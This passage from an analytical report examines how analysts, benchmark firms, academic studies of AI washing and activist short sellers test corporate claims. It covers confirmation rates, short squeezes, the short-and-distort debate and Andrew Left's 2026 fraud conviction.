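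Analysts who recommended AI companies have also underestimated them. In May 2023 most analysts rightly recommended Nvidia, but they expected it to report revenue of only about $7.2 billion for the quarter ending in July. Nvidia then told investors to expect $11 billion, and it eventually reported $13.5 billion, almost twice what the analysts had expected.

### Firms that run their own tests

Some research firms employ engineers and test products themselves. SemiAnalysis, founded by Dylan Patel, studies chips and data centres. It rents or borrows new chips and runs benchmarks on them, whereas an ordinary analyst might ask the chipmaker how fast they are. It also traces orders through chip suppliers and uses satellite images to track the construction of data centres.

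In its best-known test, SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's H100 with the MI300X from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. AMD advertised 1,307 trillion operations a second for the MI300X in a type of arithmetic that AI training uses heavily, about 32% more than the 989 trillion advertised for the H100. SemiAnalysis tested both chips for five months and published its results in December 2024. In its basic arithmetic test, the MI300X performed about 620 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 720 trillion, so the AMD chip was 14% slower. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software, which had so many bugs that the testers needed help from AMD's engineers to get good results. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed the findings with SemiAnalysis soon afterwards.

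This testing is much closer to checking a capability claim than anything in the Cerebras or Anthropic ratings. AMD's advertised figure wasn't false, because it was a theoretical maximum. Nvidia's chip also fell well short of its advertised speed. A customer choosing between the two chips needed to know how each would perform with the available software, and the only way to find out was to run them.

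SemiAnalysis earns its money from subscriptions, data and consulting. It sells to investors, who want to know about problems before the market does, and to technology companies, including some whose products it assesses. It doesn't underwrite shares, so it has no IPO fees to protect. But a chipmaker can be both a customer and a source of test hardware, so losing its goodwill would hurt SemiAnalysis much as losing access to managers hurts a bank's analyst. Only subscribers see the firm's most detailed work.

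Technical skill helps analysts less when they cannot get the evidence. In January 2025, many investors assumed that the full cost of developing an AI model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was under $6 million. DeepSeek's own paper said that this figure covered only the final training run. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. The correction was useful, but DeepSeek is private and publishes no accounts that could confirm the estimate. Time also limits what analysts can test, since a five-month benchmark would probably not reveal whether a Cerebras chip fails after two years.

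### AI washing and share prices in China

A study of many companies can show whether investors as a group see through exaggeration. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They excluded financial firms, as well as software and IT companies, for which AI may be the main business. Their results therefore concern companies such as manufacturers that talk up AI, and may not apply to AI developers.

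To measure talk, they counted 142 AI-related terms in each company's reports and investor presentations. They then had Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads both images and text, compare the charts with the text beside them. A chart with specific performance figures that match the text gets an exaggeration score near 0, while a generic picture beside grand claims gets one near 1. The two measures combine as follows:

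talk score = keyword density × (1 + exaggeration)

Qwen-VL's scores agreed fairly well with human readers' scores, with a correlation of 0.81 across 500 documents. But exaggeration has only a limited effect in the formula, so the result mostly reflects how much a company talks about AI, whether or not what it says is true. A company with a keyword density of 3 and no exaggeration scores 3, while one with a density of 1 and the maximum exaggeration scores only 2.

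Wen and Guo measured investment by combining the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data assets relative to revenue, and technical staff's share of total pay. This measures AI only roughly, because a research chemist's pay would apparently count, and a factory that rents excellent AI from a supplier could score badly.

A company counts as AI washing in a given quarter if its talk score is in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters is no higher than the industry median. By this definition, 12.4% of the observations were AI washing. The cut-offs largely determine this figure, so it isn't a count of dishonest companies. If talk and investment were unrelated, 30% of companies would meet the first condition and half of those would meet the second, which gives 15%.

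In the seven days around an earnings announcement, companies that talked more about AI had higher abnormal share returns, by about 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of talk (a typical distance from the average). Washing companies did not detectably gain more from it than others did. Over 180 days the benefit of talk disappeared, and among washing companies the same amount of extra talk was associated with returns about 7 percentage points lower. Wen and Guo describe the pattern as a gain over three to six months and a loss over six to twelve, but their tables report tests for only the seven-day and 180-day periods.

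Long-horizon investors, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, held less of a company labelled as AI washing the more it talked about AI, while short-term funds bought more of companies that talked about AI. Wen and Guo conclude that the long-horizon funds recognised the exaggeration, partly by visiting the companies, but none of their tables tests the role of the visits. A more serious problem is that the washing label depends on what a company invests over the following year, which nobody could know when it made its claims. An honest manufacturer might announce an AI project, then lose its largest customer and cancel the project. If its share price fell and careful funds sold, the data would look the same as if those funds had caught the company lying.

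The short-term gain doesn't depend on the label, so it is more reliable than the later fall. It also matches a 2025 working paper on American companies by B. Li of the University of Florida, even though the two countries have very different investors. According to Wen and Guo's summary, talk about AI raised share prices around earnings announcements, but only actual investment in AI was associated with higher returns over the next 180 trading days.

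A better test would compare the labels with cases that a regulator has confirmed. The same researchers attempt this in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026), where experts reviewed a sample of the suspected cases. The resulting labels caught 91.3% of the 1,247 company-quarters in which China's securities regulator had confirmed violations involving AI disclosures. This is encouraging for that paper's method, but it doesn't validate the labels behind the share price results, because the paper uses stricter cut-offs and a different score with the same name.

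Wen and Guo report that analysts' earnings forecasts for companies that made exaggerated AI claims became less accurate and diverged more over the following year, although they don't publish the figures. They also state that selling by long-horizon funds led analysts to downgrade these companies, but none of their tables shows the downgrades. If they are right about the order of events, the analysts' warnings came after the funds had begun to sell.

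## How often are short sellers right?

A short seller can be right because the share price falls, because later events confirm the allegation, or because the trade makes money. Often these don't happen together. In December 2012 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman announced a bet against Herbalife, which sells diet supplements through a network of distributors, and called the company a "pyramid scheme". In 2016 Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had misled consumers. The agency didn't call the company a pyramid scheme, but Ackman's case against it was fairly good. He gave up the bet in 2018 at a large loss, after the shares had about doubled.

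Only confirmation of a short seller's allegations bears directly on whether a company's claims are true. But share price changes are much easier to measure, so researchers know more about them.

### What happens to the share price

*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on hedge funds. It covers 323 campaigns between 1996 and 2019 in which a hedge fund publicly announced a bet against a company. Many of these were less thorough than a short report. About a third began in a newspaper or on television, and others at investment conferences or in letters to the fund's investors. The most common complaint was about the company's product or business model (37.5% of campaigns), while only 13.5% alleged fraud or bad accounting.

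From 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the average abnormal return was about −7%. By 100 days after, it had reached roughly −10%. The first figure slightly overstates what an investor could have gained by acting on the news, because it includes the month before the announcement. Measured from the day before the announcement, the average was about −6%. The average return was −8% when the short seller made a specific allegation and −3% when the short seller claimed little more than that the shares were overpriced, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

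Specialist activists seem to have a bigger effect. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 short reports on US-listed companies from 1996 to 2018, all by activists who had published more than one. Abnormal returns averaged −17% by 60 trading days after publication and −34% after a year. The targets were also much smaller, with a median value of $531 million, compared with about $3.8 billion in Appel and Fos's sample.

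Results varied widely around these averages. In the year starting two days after publication, half of the targets had abnormal returns of −41% or worse, but a quarter had +2% or better. The three targets of an activist called The Emperor Has No Clothes had an average abnormal return of +249% over about three months.

A fall in the share price is weak evidence that a short seller's allegation is true. In Appel and Fos's sample, companies had an average abnormal return of −10.8% around the announcement if later events confirmed the allegations, and −6.9% if they didn't. Investors apparently struggled at first to tell the two groups apart. After 200 trading days the gap had grown to about 25 percentage points, but part of that gap is circular, because a regulator's fine both confirms an allegation and lowers the price.

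The price can also recover when the allegation has some merit, so a recovery doesn't show that the allegation was false. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and the shares fell 11% that day. The company published a rebuttal and the price recovered. The SEC investigated, and in December 2020 General Electric agreed to pay $200 million over violations related to issues Markopolos had raised.

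### Whether the trade makes money

Breakout Point, a firm that tracks activist short sellers, calculated that this year's targets of the activists it follows had fallen by an average of 31% between the release of the short sellers' reports and November 12, 2026, according to Institutional Investor's *Does Culper Research’s Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International Intrigue?* The seven companies that Culper Research had targeted this year were down by about 20%, but since 2021, the shares that Culper bet against have declined by an average of only 3%.

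The 3% figure covers each campaign to its end, but the 2026 campaigns are still open, so the 20% could shrink if prices recover. Much of the 20% also comes from one company, the solar manufacturer T1 Energy, whose stock has fallen by more than 82% since Culper's report in January. If most of that drop came before November 12, the other six stocks fell by an average of roughly 10%.

None of these figures shows what Culper earned, and activists seldom say when they closed a position. A 3% fall earns $3,000 on a $100,000 short position, and a borrowing fee of 20% a year would use that up in about 55 days. But a seller who bought the shares back soon after publication could have made a good profit even if the price later recovered.

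Abnormal returns also don't show whether short sellers made money. If a target's shares rise, but by less than the market, a short seller loses money unless they also bought something that rose with the market.

Hu and Walther (2020), in *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers’ Performance*, found that activist short sellers who had predicted returns well didn't consistently do so again. But some were consistently better than others at picking companies that later lost their stock exchange listing. What happened to an activist's past targets is therefore a better guide to their next report than how far the targets' shares fell.

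### How often later events confirm the allegation

Some confirmations are indisputable. In July 2014 the activist short seller Gotham City Research published a report on Let's Gowex, a Spanish wireless internet provider, and within days the chief executive admitted to falsifying the accounts. Most cases are much less clear, so the confirmation rate depends heavily on what the researcher counts as confirmation.

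Appel and Fos checked campaigns in Activist Insight, a commercial database with a timeline for each one, against later news and financial reports, and found that events confirmed 34% of them. They ignored share prices when judging whether a campaign was confirmed. They also left out campaigns that alleged only general overvaluation, which made up 27% of the full sample. That is reasonable, because no regulator or court will ever rule that a share was too expensive, but it means the 34% covers only the more specific allegations. The regressions cover 171 campaigns, so chance alone could easily move the rate by seven percentage points in either direction.

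Their coding was also fairly generous and, they acknowledge, partly subjective. They counted Herbalife as a success, along with a 2016 campaign in which the hedge fund Kerrisdale Capital said that Adeptus Health had saturated its markets and had unhappy customers. Adeptus fired its chief executive later that year and filed for bankruptcy in 2017, which fits the allegations but doesn't show that Kerrisdale had identified the cause. In another case, Kerrisdale argued in 2013 that the chip designer EZchip was vulnerable to competitors, and Cisco announced a competing chip six months later.

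The EZchip campaign was a good forecast, but it didn't show that EZchip had said anything false. Many business criticisms are like this. A short seller who predicts that a rival will overtake an AI developer may be right even if all the developer's claims were accurate.

Verifiable allegations, which evidence existing at the time could prove or refute, are more relevant to checking claims. An allegation that a company's chips often fail within two years is verifiable if somebody has the failure records, but a prediction that customers will leave is not. Verifiable allegations made up 23% of the campaigns from the database. Appel and Fos describe them as about two-thirds more likely to be confirmed. The gap in their regression is 24 percentage points, about two-thirds of the overall confirmation rate of 34%. This implies that later events confirmed roughly half of the verifiable allegations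 and slightly more than a quarter of the others. Neither the subject of the allegation nor coverage by a famous newspaper or television channel made much difference.

In a 2019 working paper that Appel and Fos cite, Kartapanis found that about 30% of fraud allegations by a wider range of short sellers were eventually confirmed. The two rates are close, but they may not be comparable, because confirming a fraud takes much stronger evidence than confirming that a company faced tough competition.

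A strict definition gives a far lower number. Brendel and Ryans recorded several events that followed the 351 short reports:

| Event after the short report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| The company lost its stock exchange listing | 25% |
| The company restated its accounts | 15% |
| The SEC took accounting or auditing enforcement action | 6% |
| The SEC's action addressed issues in the report | about 4% |

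The 4% in the last row combines two of the paper's findings, the rate of SEC action and the 64% of those actions that specifically addressed issues the short seller had raised. More than half of the reports (54%) alleged securities fraud. Even if all the matching SEC actions concerned those reports, only about 7% of the fraud allegations led to one. The SEC has limited staff and doesn't pursue every case it could, and 39% of the targets were based abroad, which may have made investigations harder. So 4% is surely too low as an estimate of how many reports were accurate. The 25% of targets that lost their listing would also be a poor estimate, because weak companies often lose their listing without having deceived anyone.

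Appel and Fos also compared targets with similar companies for five years before and after each campaign, a method that doesn't depend on judging each allegation. After a campaign, the yearly chance that a target would force out its chief executive rose by about 4 percentage points more than at similar companies, where it averaged 2.6%. The chance of a lawsuit rose by 10 percentage points more, and bankruptcies became more common. Average profitability didn't change. The lawsuits are the weakest evidence, because shareholders' lawyers often copy their allegations from short reports. The dismissals are harder to explain if the campaigns were mostly baseless, though a board might also dismiss a chief executive to calm investors.

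### Why an unconfirmed allegation may still be true

Confirming a short seller's allegation requires someone with access to investigate and publish the result. An allegation about a company's internal records can stay unconfirmed forever if no regulator asks for them. The company might also fix the problem quietly, or a buyer might take over the company and have no reason to publicise what it found.

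Companies sometimes hire outside lawyers to investigate an allegation, but they don't have to publish the findings, because the lawyers' work is confidential. Brendel and Ryans found 14 such investigations. Three publicly cleared the company and six found wrongdoing. In the other five, the company never released the results and lost its listing. Brendel and Ryans think the lawyers probably found wrongdoing in those five as well, which is plausible. However, a researcher who counted only published findings would record all five as unconfirmed.

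Only 31% of companies in the sample responded to a short report within two weeks, usually with a denial, and none simply admitted that the allegations were true. A company could give more than one of the responses below.

| Company's response | Share of reports | Abnormal return, three days around the report | Abnormal return, through the following year | Lost its listing | SEC enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
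| Denial | 28% | −14% | −37% | 26% | 3% |
| Lawsuit, filed or threatened | 6% | −16% | −46% | 50% | 0% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | −24% | −35% | 50% | 29% |
| No response | 69% | 0% | −31% | 24% | 7% |

On average, the shares of companies that stayed silent barely moved when the report came out. Brendel and Ryans conclude that the market's first reaction is an effective indicator of a report's merit, but their own table gives this only limited support. A year later, the silent companies had lost almost as much as the ones that replied, and they were about as likely to face SEC enforcement or lose their listing. It seems more likely that investors were slow to notice or believe some of the reports.

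A lawsuit against the short seller doesn't show that the allegations are false either. Companies sometimes sue as a bluff, hoping that an activist with little money will withdraw the report to avoid legal costs. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* covers 266 companies that threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the next year, the companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month. Some of the lawsuits may still have been justified. The window maker Tecnoglass has sued Culper over a 2025 report that Tecnoglass calls fake. Its shares are down about 30% since the report, so the campaign counts as a success under Breakout Point's method, but the court hasn't ruled.

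An internal investigation is the most informative response in the table. The SEC later took action against 29% of the companies that launched one, more than four times the average, though that is only about four of 14 cases. Investigations are expensive, and directors are legally required to start one only when they see serious signs of wrongdoing.

### What a one-in-three record is worth

If later events confirm only a third of allegations, a reader who treats every short report as proof will be wrong more often than right. The reports can still be very informative, depending on how common the problem is among all companies. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of hidden fraud.

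Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies are committing serious fraud. Activists accuse 24 companies, and 8 of those accusations are correct. For now, assume that the truth always comes out eventually.

| Illustrative numbers | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused by an activist | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Not accused | 22 | 954 | 976 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Before anyone publishes a report, a given company has a 3% chance of being a fraud (30 out of 1,000). After an accusation, the chance is 33% (8 out of 24), eleven times as high. That is reason enough for an auditor to look at the records or for an investor to ask hard questions before buying, though not enough to conclude that the company is a fraud.

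The absence of a report is much less informative. Of the 976 companies that nobody accused, 22 are frauds, so the chance of fraud falls only from 3% to about 2.3%. An AI company shouldn't get much credit just because activists haven't accused it, particularly if it is private and they couldn't have profited from exposing it.

The same 33% record would show almost no skill if the problem were common. For example, if 30% of companies exaggerated what their products can do, an activist who accused companies of this at random would be right 30% of the time. In AI, exaggeration may well be much more common than fraud, so a short report that says only that a company oversells its AI needs good evidence of its own, whatever the activist's past record.

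Activ​ist short sellers are also more likely to target companies whose accounts already look suspicious. A formula that detects signs of earnings manipulation in published accounts flagged 28% of the targets in Brendel and Ryans's sample, compared with 16% of listed companies generally. If 10% of companies with such suspicious accounts were frauds, an accusation would raise the probability of fraud to 33%. The accusation would still be useful, but a careful reader of the accounts would already have had some reason for suspicion.

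The confirmation rate understates how often short sellers are right if some frauds are never proved. If another 4 of the 24 accused companies had committed such frauds, half of the accusations would be true, but the confirmation rate would still be one in three. Generous coding can raise the rate by counting an allegation as confirmed when the company failed for some other reason. The 34% in Appel and Fos's study could therefore be above or below the share of allegations that were true.

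Several signs can help a reader judge a particular report. Verifiable allegations have a better record, as do activists whose past targets lost their listings. Knowing how heavily traders shorted the company before publication also helps. In *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas describe their study of campaigns that alleged fraud. Companies that were heavily shorted before the activist published did 25 percentage points worse over the next year than lightly shorted ones, even after allowing for the activist's track record. The heavily shorted companies were also more likely to restate their accounts or lose their listing for poor performance. Sellers presumably bet more when their evidence was stronger, although heavy shorting can also mean that other investors had already noticed the problem.

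### How many frauds short sellers find

A short seller whose accusations were always correct might still miss most frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) starts from a set of frauds and examines who exposed them. It covers 216 cases at US companies with more than $750 million of assets between 1996 and 2004. The cases come from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Almost all of the companies settled without admitting anything, so these are alleged frauds. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own management or directors.

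| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases | What happened to those who spoke up |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 82% of those named said they were fired, forced out or given very different duties |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Unknown, since the researchers couldn't identify them |
| Analysts | 13.8% | No more likely to be promoted, but less likely to be demoted |
| Journalists | 13% | More likely to find a better job |
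| Industry regulators, other than the SEC | 13% | Unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half lost the client within about a year |

The analysts' share comes from Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Short sellers exposed about 22 cases of fraud and analysts about 21. That is surprisingly good for analysts, who rarely advise selling. A few sceptical analysts may account for most of their cases, since it takes only one to expose a fraud.

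The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. They often have good reasons to stay anonymous, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever short interest in the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. Some of those traders may only have heard a rumour that an employee had started. The study period also ended before activist short sellers became common. In Brendel and Ryans's sample, short reports rose from 2.5 a year before 2010 to 35 a year afterwards, so short sellers might well find a larger share of frauds today.

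Traders who never publish anything seem to detect misconduct too. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) examined companies that had misrepresented their finances. Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe. The public also found out sooner when short selling was heavier. But the study starts from companies that had been caught, and plenty of honest companies attract short sellers too.

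Journalists did better in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose from 13% to almost a quarter, while the auditors' share fell from about 10% to 7%. A reporter can build a career on exposing a famous company, but half of the auditors who exposed a client lost that client, compared with about 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company and didn't reveal the fraud. Auditors' share of cases rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

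All of these proportions cover only frauds that somebody eventually caught. If nobody is good at finding falsified safety tests, those cases won't appear in the data, even if short sellers are good at finding fake revenue.

Dyck and colleagues argue that access explains much of the pattern. Employees come across evidence of fraud during their normal work, while a short seller has to search for it from outside without knowing whether it exists. Health care employees often have a financial incentive to report fraud as well, because their companies bill the government a lot and US law lets someone who reports a fraud against the government keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in all other industries.

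## What distorts what short sellers investigate and publish?

An activist short seller may find a real problem at a company and still not publish it, because the work pays only if the share price falls far enough and soon enough. Suppose a firm spends $300,000 on an investigation, including salaries, lawyers and private investigators, and shorts $2 million of the target's shares. The price has to fall by 15% for the firm to break even, or by 20% if it also pays a borrowing fee of 20% a year for three months. With a $20 million position, a fall of 6.5% would cover both the investigation and the borrowing fee.

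A short seller with little capital needs to find problems serious enough to make the share price collapse. It can't afford to expose an exaggeration that would lower the price by only 5%, however clear the evidence. A company could overstate its model's accuracy for years without attracting an activist short seller if investors didn't care much about accuracy.

On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas write that a short seller publishes only if the expected fall in the share price exceeds a threshold, which rises with the cost and risk of shorting. Their data on fraud campaigns fit this. Heavy shorting before publication was a stronger sign of trouble when borrowing fees were high, presumably because only sellers with good evidence were willing to pay them. High fees therefore probably reduce the number of reports but improve their quality.

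Activists also need shares they can borrow and a price they can move. Small companies' share prices are easier to move, but their shares are often hard to borrow. Microsoft's shares are easy to borrow, but proof that one of its AI products didn't work would hardly affect the price. Some traders buy put options instead of borrowing shares. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls, and the buyer can lose only what the option cost.

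Short sellers' need for a quick fall in the share price probably also influences what they choose to allege. Investors can quickly understand a claim that a company's biggest customer doesn't exist, but a flaw in how the company tested its model takes longer to explain, and few investors could confirm it.

Short reports are also one-sided, because short sellers have no financial incentive to list a company's strengths. Careful wording can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) describes a 2016 article about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, by the pseudonymous author SkyTides. SkyTides claimed to have "evidence of yet another whistleblower payoff". The evidence was that a court had sealed parts of a former employee's complaint, from which SkyTides inferred a settlement, and from the settlement a payoff. Mitts found no clearly false statement in the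 article. It was literally true that people had made allegations against the company, whether or not the allegations were true.

### When bad news raises the price

Publishing is risky even for a short seller with good evidence. *How Can Bad News Increase Price?* (Stice-Lawrence, Wong and Zhao, 2021) examined 1,427 campaigns by prominent short sellers between 2006 and 2020 and found that the share price initially rose in about 30% of them. When Hindenburg criticised the cryptocurrency company Riot Blockchain in December 2017, the shares rose 46% that day and 130% within five trading days. They later lost all of the first day's gain.

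Some of these reports may have been weak, or less damaging than investors had feared. But about half of the initial rises fully reversed within three months, compared with about a third of the initial falls. Stice-Lawrence and colleagues attribute much of the difference to short squeezes. Other traders can infer from a report that somebody probably has a large short position, and they may buy shares to force that person out. As the price rises, the short seller's broker demands more collateral, and a seller who can't provide it has to buy the shares back at a loss. Company insiders also tended to buy more in the suspected squeezes.

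The researchers estimated that short sellers lost $68 million to $83 million in each of 204 suspected squeezes. In the 1,018 cases where the price fell immediately, they gained an average of $27 million to $39 million. The loss estimates are probably too high, because they assume that short sellers bought the shares back at the highest price in a short period after the report. Still, squeezes are hard to avoid, because little that the researchers could observe before publication predicted which reports would lead to one.

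This gives even an honest activist a good reason to buy back most of the shares soon after publishing, which traders call covering. It also weakens the penalty for being wrong. An activist who covers within an hour keeps the profit from the first fall in the share price even if the allegation turns out to be false a year later, and by then risks only a damaged reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

### Who pays for the research

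Some activist firms, such as Carson Block's Muddy Waters, run funds for outside investors. Others have little money of their own and work with hedge funds that can take much larger positions. In a typical arrangement, the fund sees the research before publication and pays the activist a share of its trading profits.

Hindenburg's 2023 report on the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, led to a fall of more than $100 billion in the market value of Adani's companies. Hindenburg said the following year that it had earned about $4.1 million through one investor's bets against Adani and about $31,000 from its own bets. After paying for two years of research and its legal costs, it expected to do little better than break even. An investor who provides most of a short seller's income could influence which companies it investigates and when it publishes, and readers often don't know who the investor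 is.

Whistleblower programs reward accuracy more directly than short positions do, because an award depends on what the SEC can prove rather than on the share price. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Block has received one of these awards, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. But awards are uncertain and can take years, so they are a poor source of money for regular expenses such as salaries. Newsletter subscriptions provide steadier income, although publishers then need to keep finding interesting problems to write about.

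### The dispute over manipulation

In a "short and distort" scheme, a trader bets against a company and spreads false or misleading information to lower its share price. Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, looked for signs of this in 1,720 pseudonymous articles published from 2010 to 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors write about companies. The articles criticised companies worth at least $2 billion, and Mitts compared them with similar articles by authors who used their real names.

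After the pseudonymous articles, share prices tended to fall and then recover within days. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion. Trading in put options was unusually heavy around publication, and trading in calls increased relative to puts two to five days later. Somebody who knew an article was coming and expected the fall to be brief would trade in roughly this way. Mitts acknowledges that he can't prove the authors made the trades.

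To explain why investors would keep believing such authors, Mitts uses a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque. Readers start out thinking that good and bad news about a company are equally likely. After an author publishes bad news, they estimate:

chance that the bad news is true = ρp + (1 − ρ)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Here p is how often the author's private information is right, q is how often a dishonest author reports it truthfully, and ρ is the readers' confidence that the author is honest. Suppose p is 90%, q is 50%, and readers are 80% sure that an unknown author is honest. They should think the author's bad news is 82% likely to be true. If they discover that the author is dishonest, the figure drops to 50%, so the author's next article gives them no information. A pseudonymous author can return to 82% by adopting a new name, which an author who uses a real name can't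 easily do.

Block reanalysed Mitts's data in *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022), a paper filed with the SEC. Only 20.9% of the authors had disclosed a short position in the company they criticised. Counting every author whose position was missing from the data as short would raise the proportion to only about 41%. Share prices did not fall and then rebound after articles by authors who disclosed a short position.

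Block traced the V to 402 of the remaining articles, which appeared within ten days of an earnings announcement, when prices and options trading often jump anyway. The other 959 barely moved prices, with an average abnormal return of about −0.3% over three days. Block also reported that the V disappeared when the sample included companies worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and that the $20.1 billion was only 0.02% of the combined market value in the study.

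Mitts has replied that some authors could have lied about their positions. This is possible, because manipulators have an obvious reason to hide their bets. They might also publish near an earnings announcement, when other news would disguise the effect, so leaving out those articles could remove some manipulation from the data. But these possibilities aren't evidence that either happened. Both men also have money at stake, since Block earns money by shorting companies and Mitts has consulted for companies that short sellers targeted. Block's objections are still serious enough that we can learn little from Mitts's results about firms such as Muddy Waters, which publish under their own names and disclose their bets.

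Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas studied activists more directly and found that about a third of the fraud campaigns in their sample showed a V-shaped price pattern within the five-day period around publication. But in the long run, those targets performed about as badly as the rest. The researchers also found no systematic evidence of rapid covering. This doesn't rule out quick exits by the activists themselves, who can cover while other traders open new short positions.

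As with General Electric, scrutiny of the advertising technology company AppLovin continued after its shares recovered. The shares fell 20% on the day of a Muddy Waters report in 2025, but by late October they were up more than 70% for the year. Institutional Investor reported that the SEC had begun investigating the company, including some of the issues that Muddy Waters and two other short sellers had raised. AppLovin denied Muddy Waters's claims.

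### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, became famous for early warnings about the property developer China Evergrande and the drug company Valeant. On June 1, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him on 13 of 17 counts, one for running a securities fraud scheme and 12 for securities fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, Left made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by using public comments to move share prices and then quickly trading the other way.

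In one of the trades, in November 2018, Left bet that Nvidia's shares would rise. Left invited a fund manager to "make some fast money" on the company, and then bought call options due to expire in three days. Left told Citron's followers that Citron was buying Nvidia, and predicted that the shares, which cost about $144, would reach $165 before they fell to $120. Less than two hours later, with the shares at about $150, Left sold the whole position for a profit of at least $960,000.

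Another trade involved Roku, the maker of TV streaming devices. Prosecutors said that Left shorted the shares in January 2019, called the company "uninvestible" on Twitter, and then falsely suggested that he had no position in it. Left made $700,000 that day, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026).

The jury could convict Left without deciding what Nvidia or Roku was worth, because the alleged deception concerned Left's own trading. Prosecutors relied on the idea of a half-truth, a statement that misleads by leaving out something important. Left had warned readers that Citron might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that Left should have said Citron would trade, because Left had already placed orders to close positions at prices far from the published targets. They also presented evidence that Left hid financial ties to hedge funds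 while portraying Citron as independent.

Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that regulators later pursued some of Left's targets for fraud. A short seller can therefore be right about a company and still defraud readers of the research.

Left testified that the posts were honest opinions and that no law sets a minimum time for holding a position after commenting on it. *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary* (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Left asked the SEC in 2025 how long a commentator must wait before trading. Block objects that the judge took the half-truth rule from a Supreme Court case about companies' official filings, and that it shouldn't apply to opinions posted online. Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated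 form, which included a charge the judge had dismissed before the trial.

In late August 2026, Left was awaiting sentencing at a hearing set for August 31. He faced up to 25 years in prison on the main count and planned to appeal after the sentence. Some investors told Institutional Investor that they would wait for the result before deciding whether to keep investing in activist short selling.

Activist short sellers began changing their disclosures soon after Left's indictment in 2024. Muddy Waters used to say it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its short position when it published, and has since added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of shares just before publication and would buy lots back immediately afterwards. These warnings are more useful than saying that the author "may" trade, because readers learn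 not to treat the short position as a sign of lasting confidence. They also protect the author, so even a firm that plans to hold its position for a year has a reason to publish them.

### Defamation suits and position reports

A company that sues a short seller for defamation in the United States must show that the report contains a false statement of fact, since the law protects opinions. Prominent companies often also have to prove that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Many states let a defendant ask the court to dismiss a weak case early and order the company to pay the defendant's legal costs. Narrow wording like SkyTides's makes a suit even harder to win.

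Companies that sue short sellers do sometimes succeed. In July 2018 Quinton Mathews, writing on Seeking Alpha under the pseudonym Rota Fortunae, said that Farmland Partners, a company that owns farms, risked insolvency. Its shares fell 39% in a day. Farmland sued, and in 2021 Mathews admitted that key claims were wrong and agreed to pay the company more than he had made on the trade. The admission came almost three years after the article, too late for investors who had sold on the first day. Tecnoglass's suit against Culper could also show whether Culper's allegations are true, but only if it gets far enough for both sides to produce their evidence.

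Left's conviction gives companies another way to respond to short sellers. Fenwick advises technology companies to save short sellers' posts and look for suspicious trading around their reports, and says the verdict may help when the research is hard to prove false. Examining the trades could expose real fraud by short sellers, but it also lets a company attack a short seller's trading without answering the allegations.

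To make short positions more visible, the SEC adopted a rule in October 2023 requiring investment managers to report large short positions each month, including daily changes. A federal appeals court told the SEC in August 2025 to reconsider the rule's economic effects but left the rule in place. That December the SEC postponed the first reports until 2028. Readers still wouldn't learn from the published data whether a particular activist had closed its short position, because the SEC would publish only the total for each company, without names, several weeks later.

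### Deterring abuse and deterring research

Honest short sellers can easily avoid much of the conduct behind the Left verdict. They can disclose that they plan to cover quickly, name any funds that pay them, and avoid claiming a position they don't have. None of this would stop them from exposing a company that lies about its technology.

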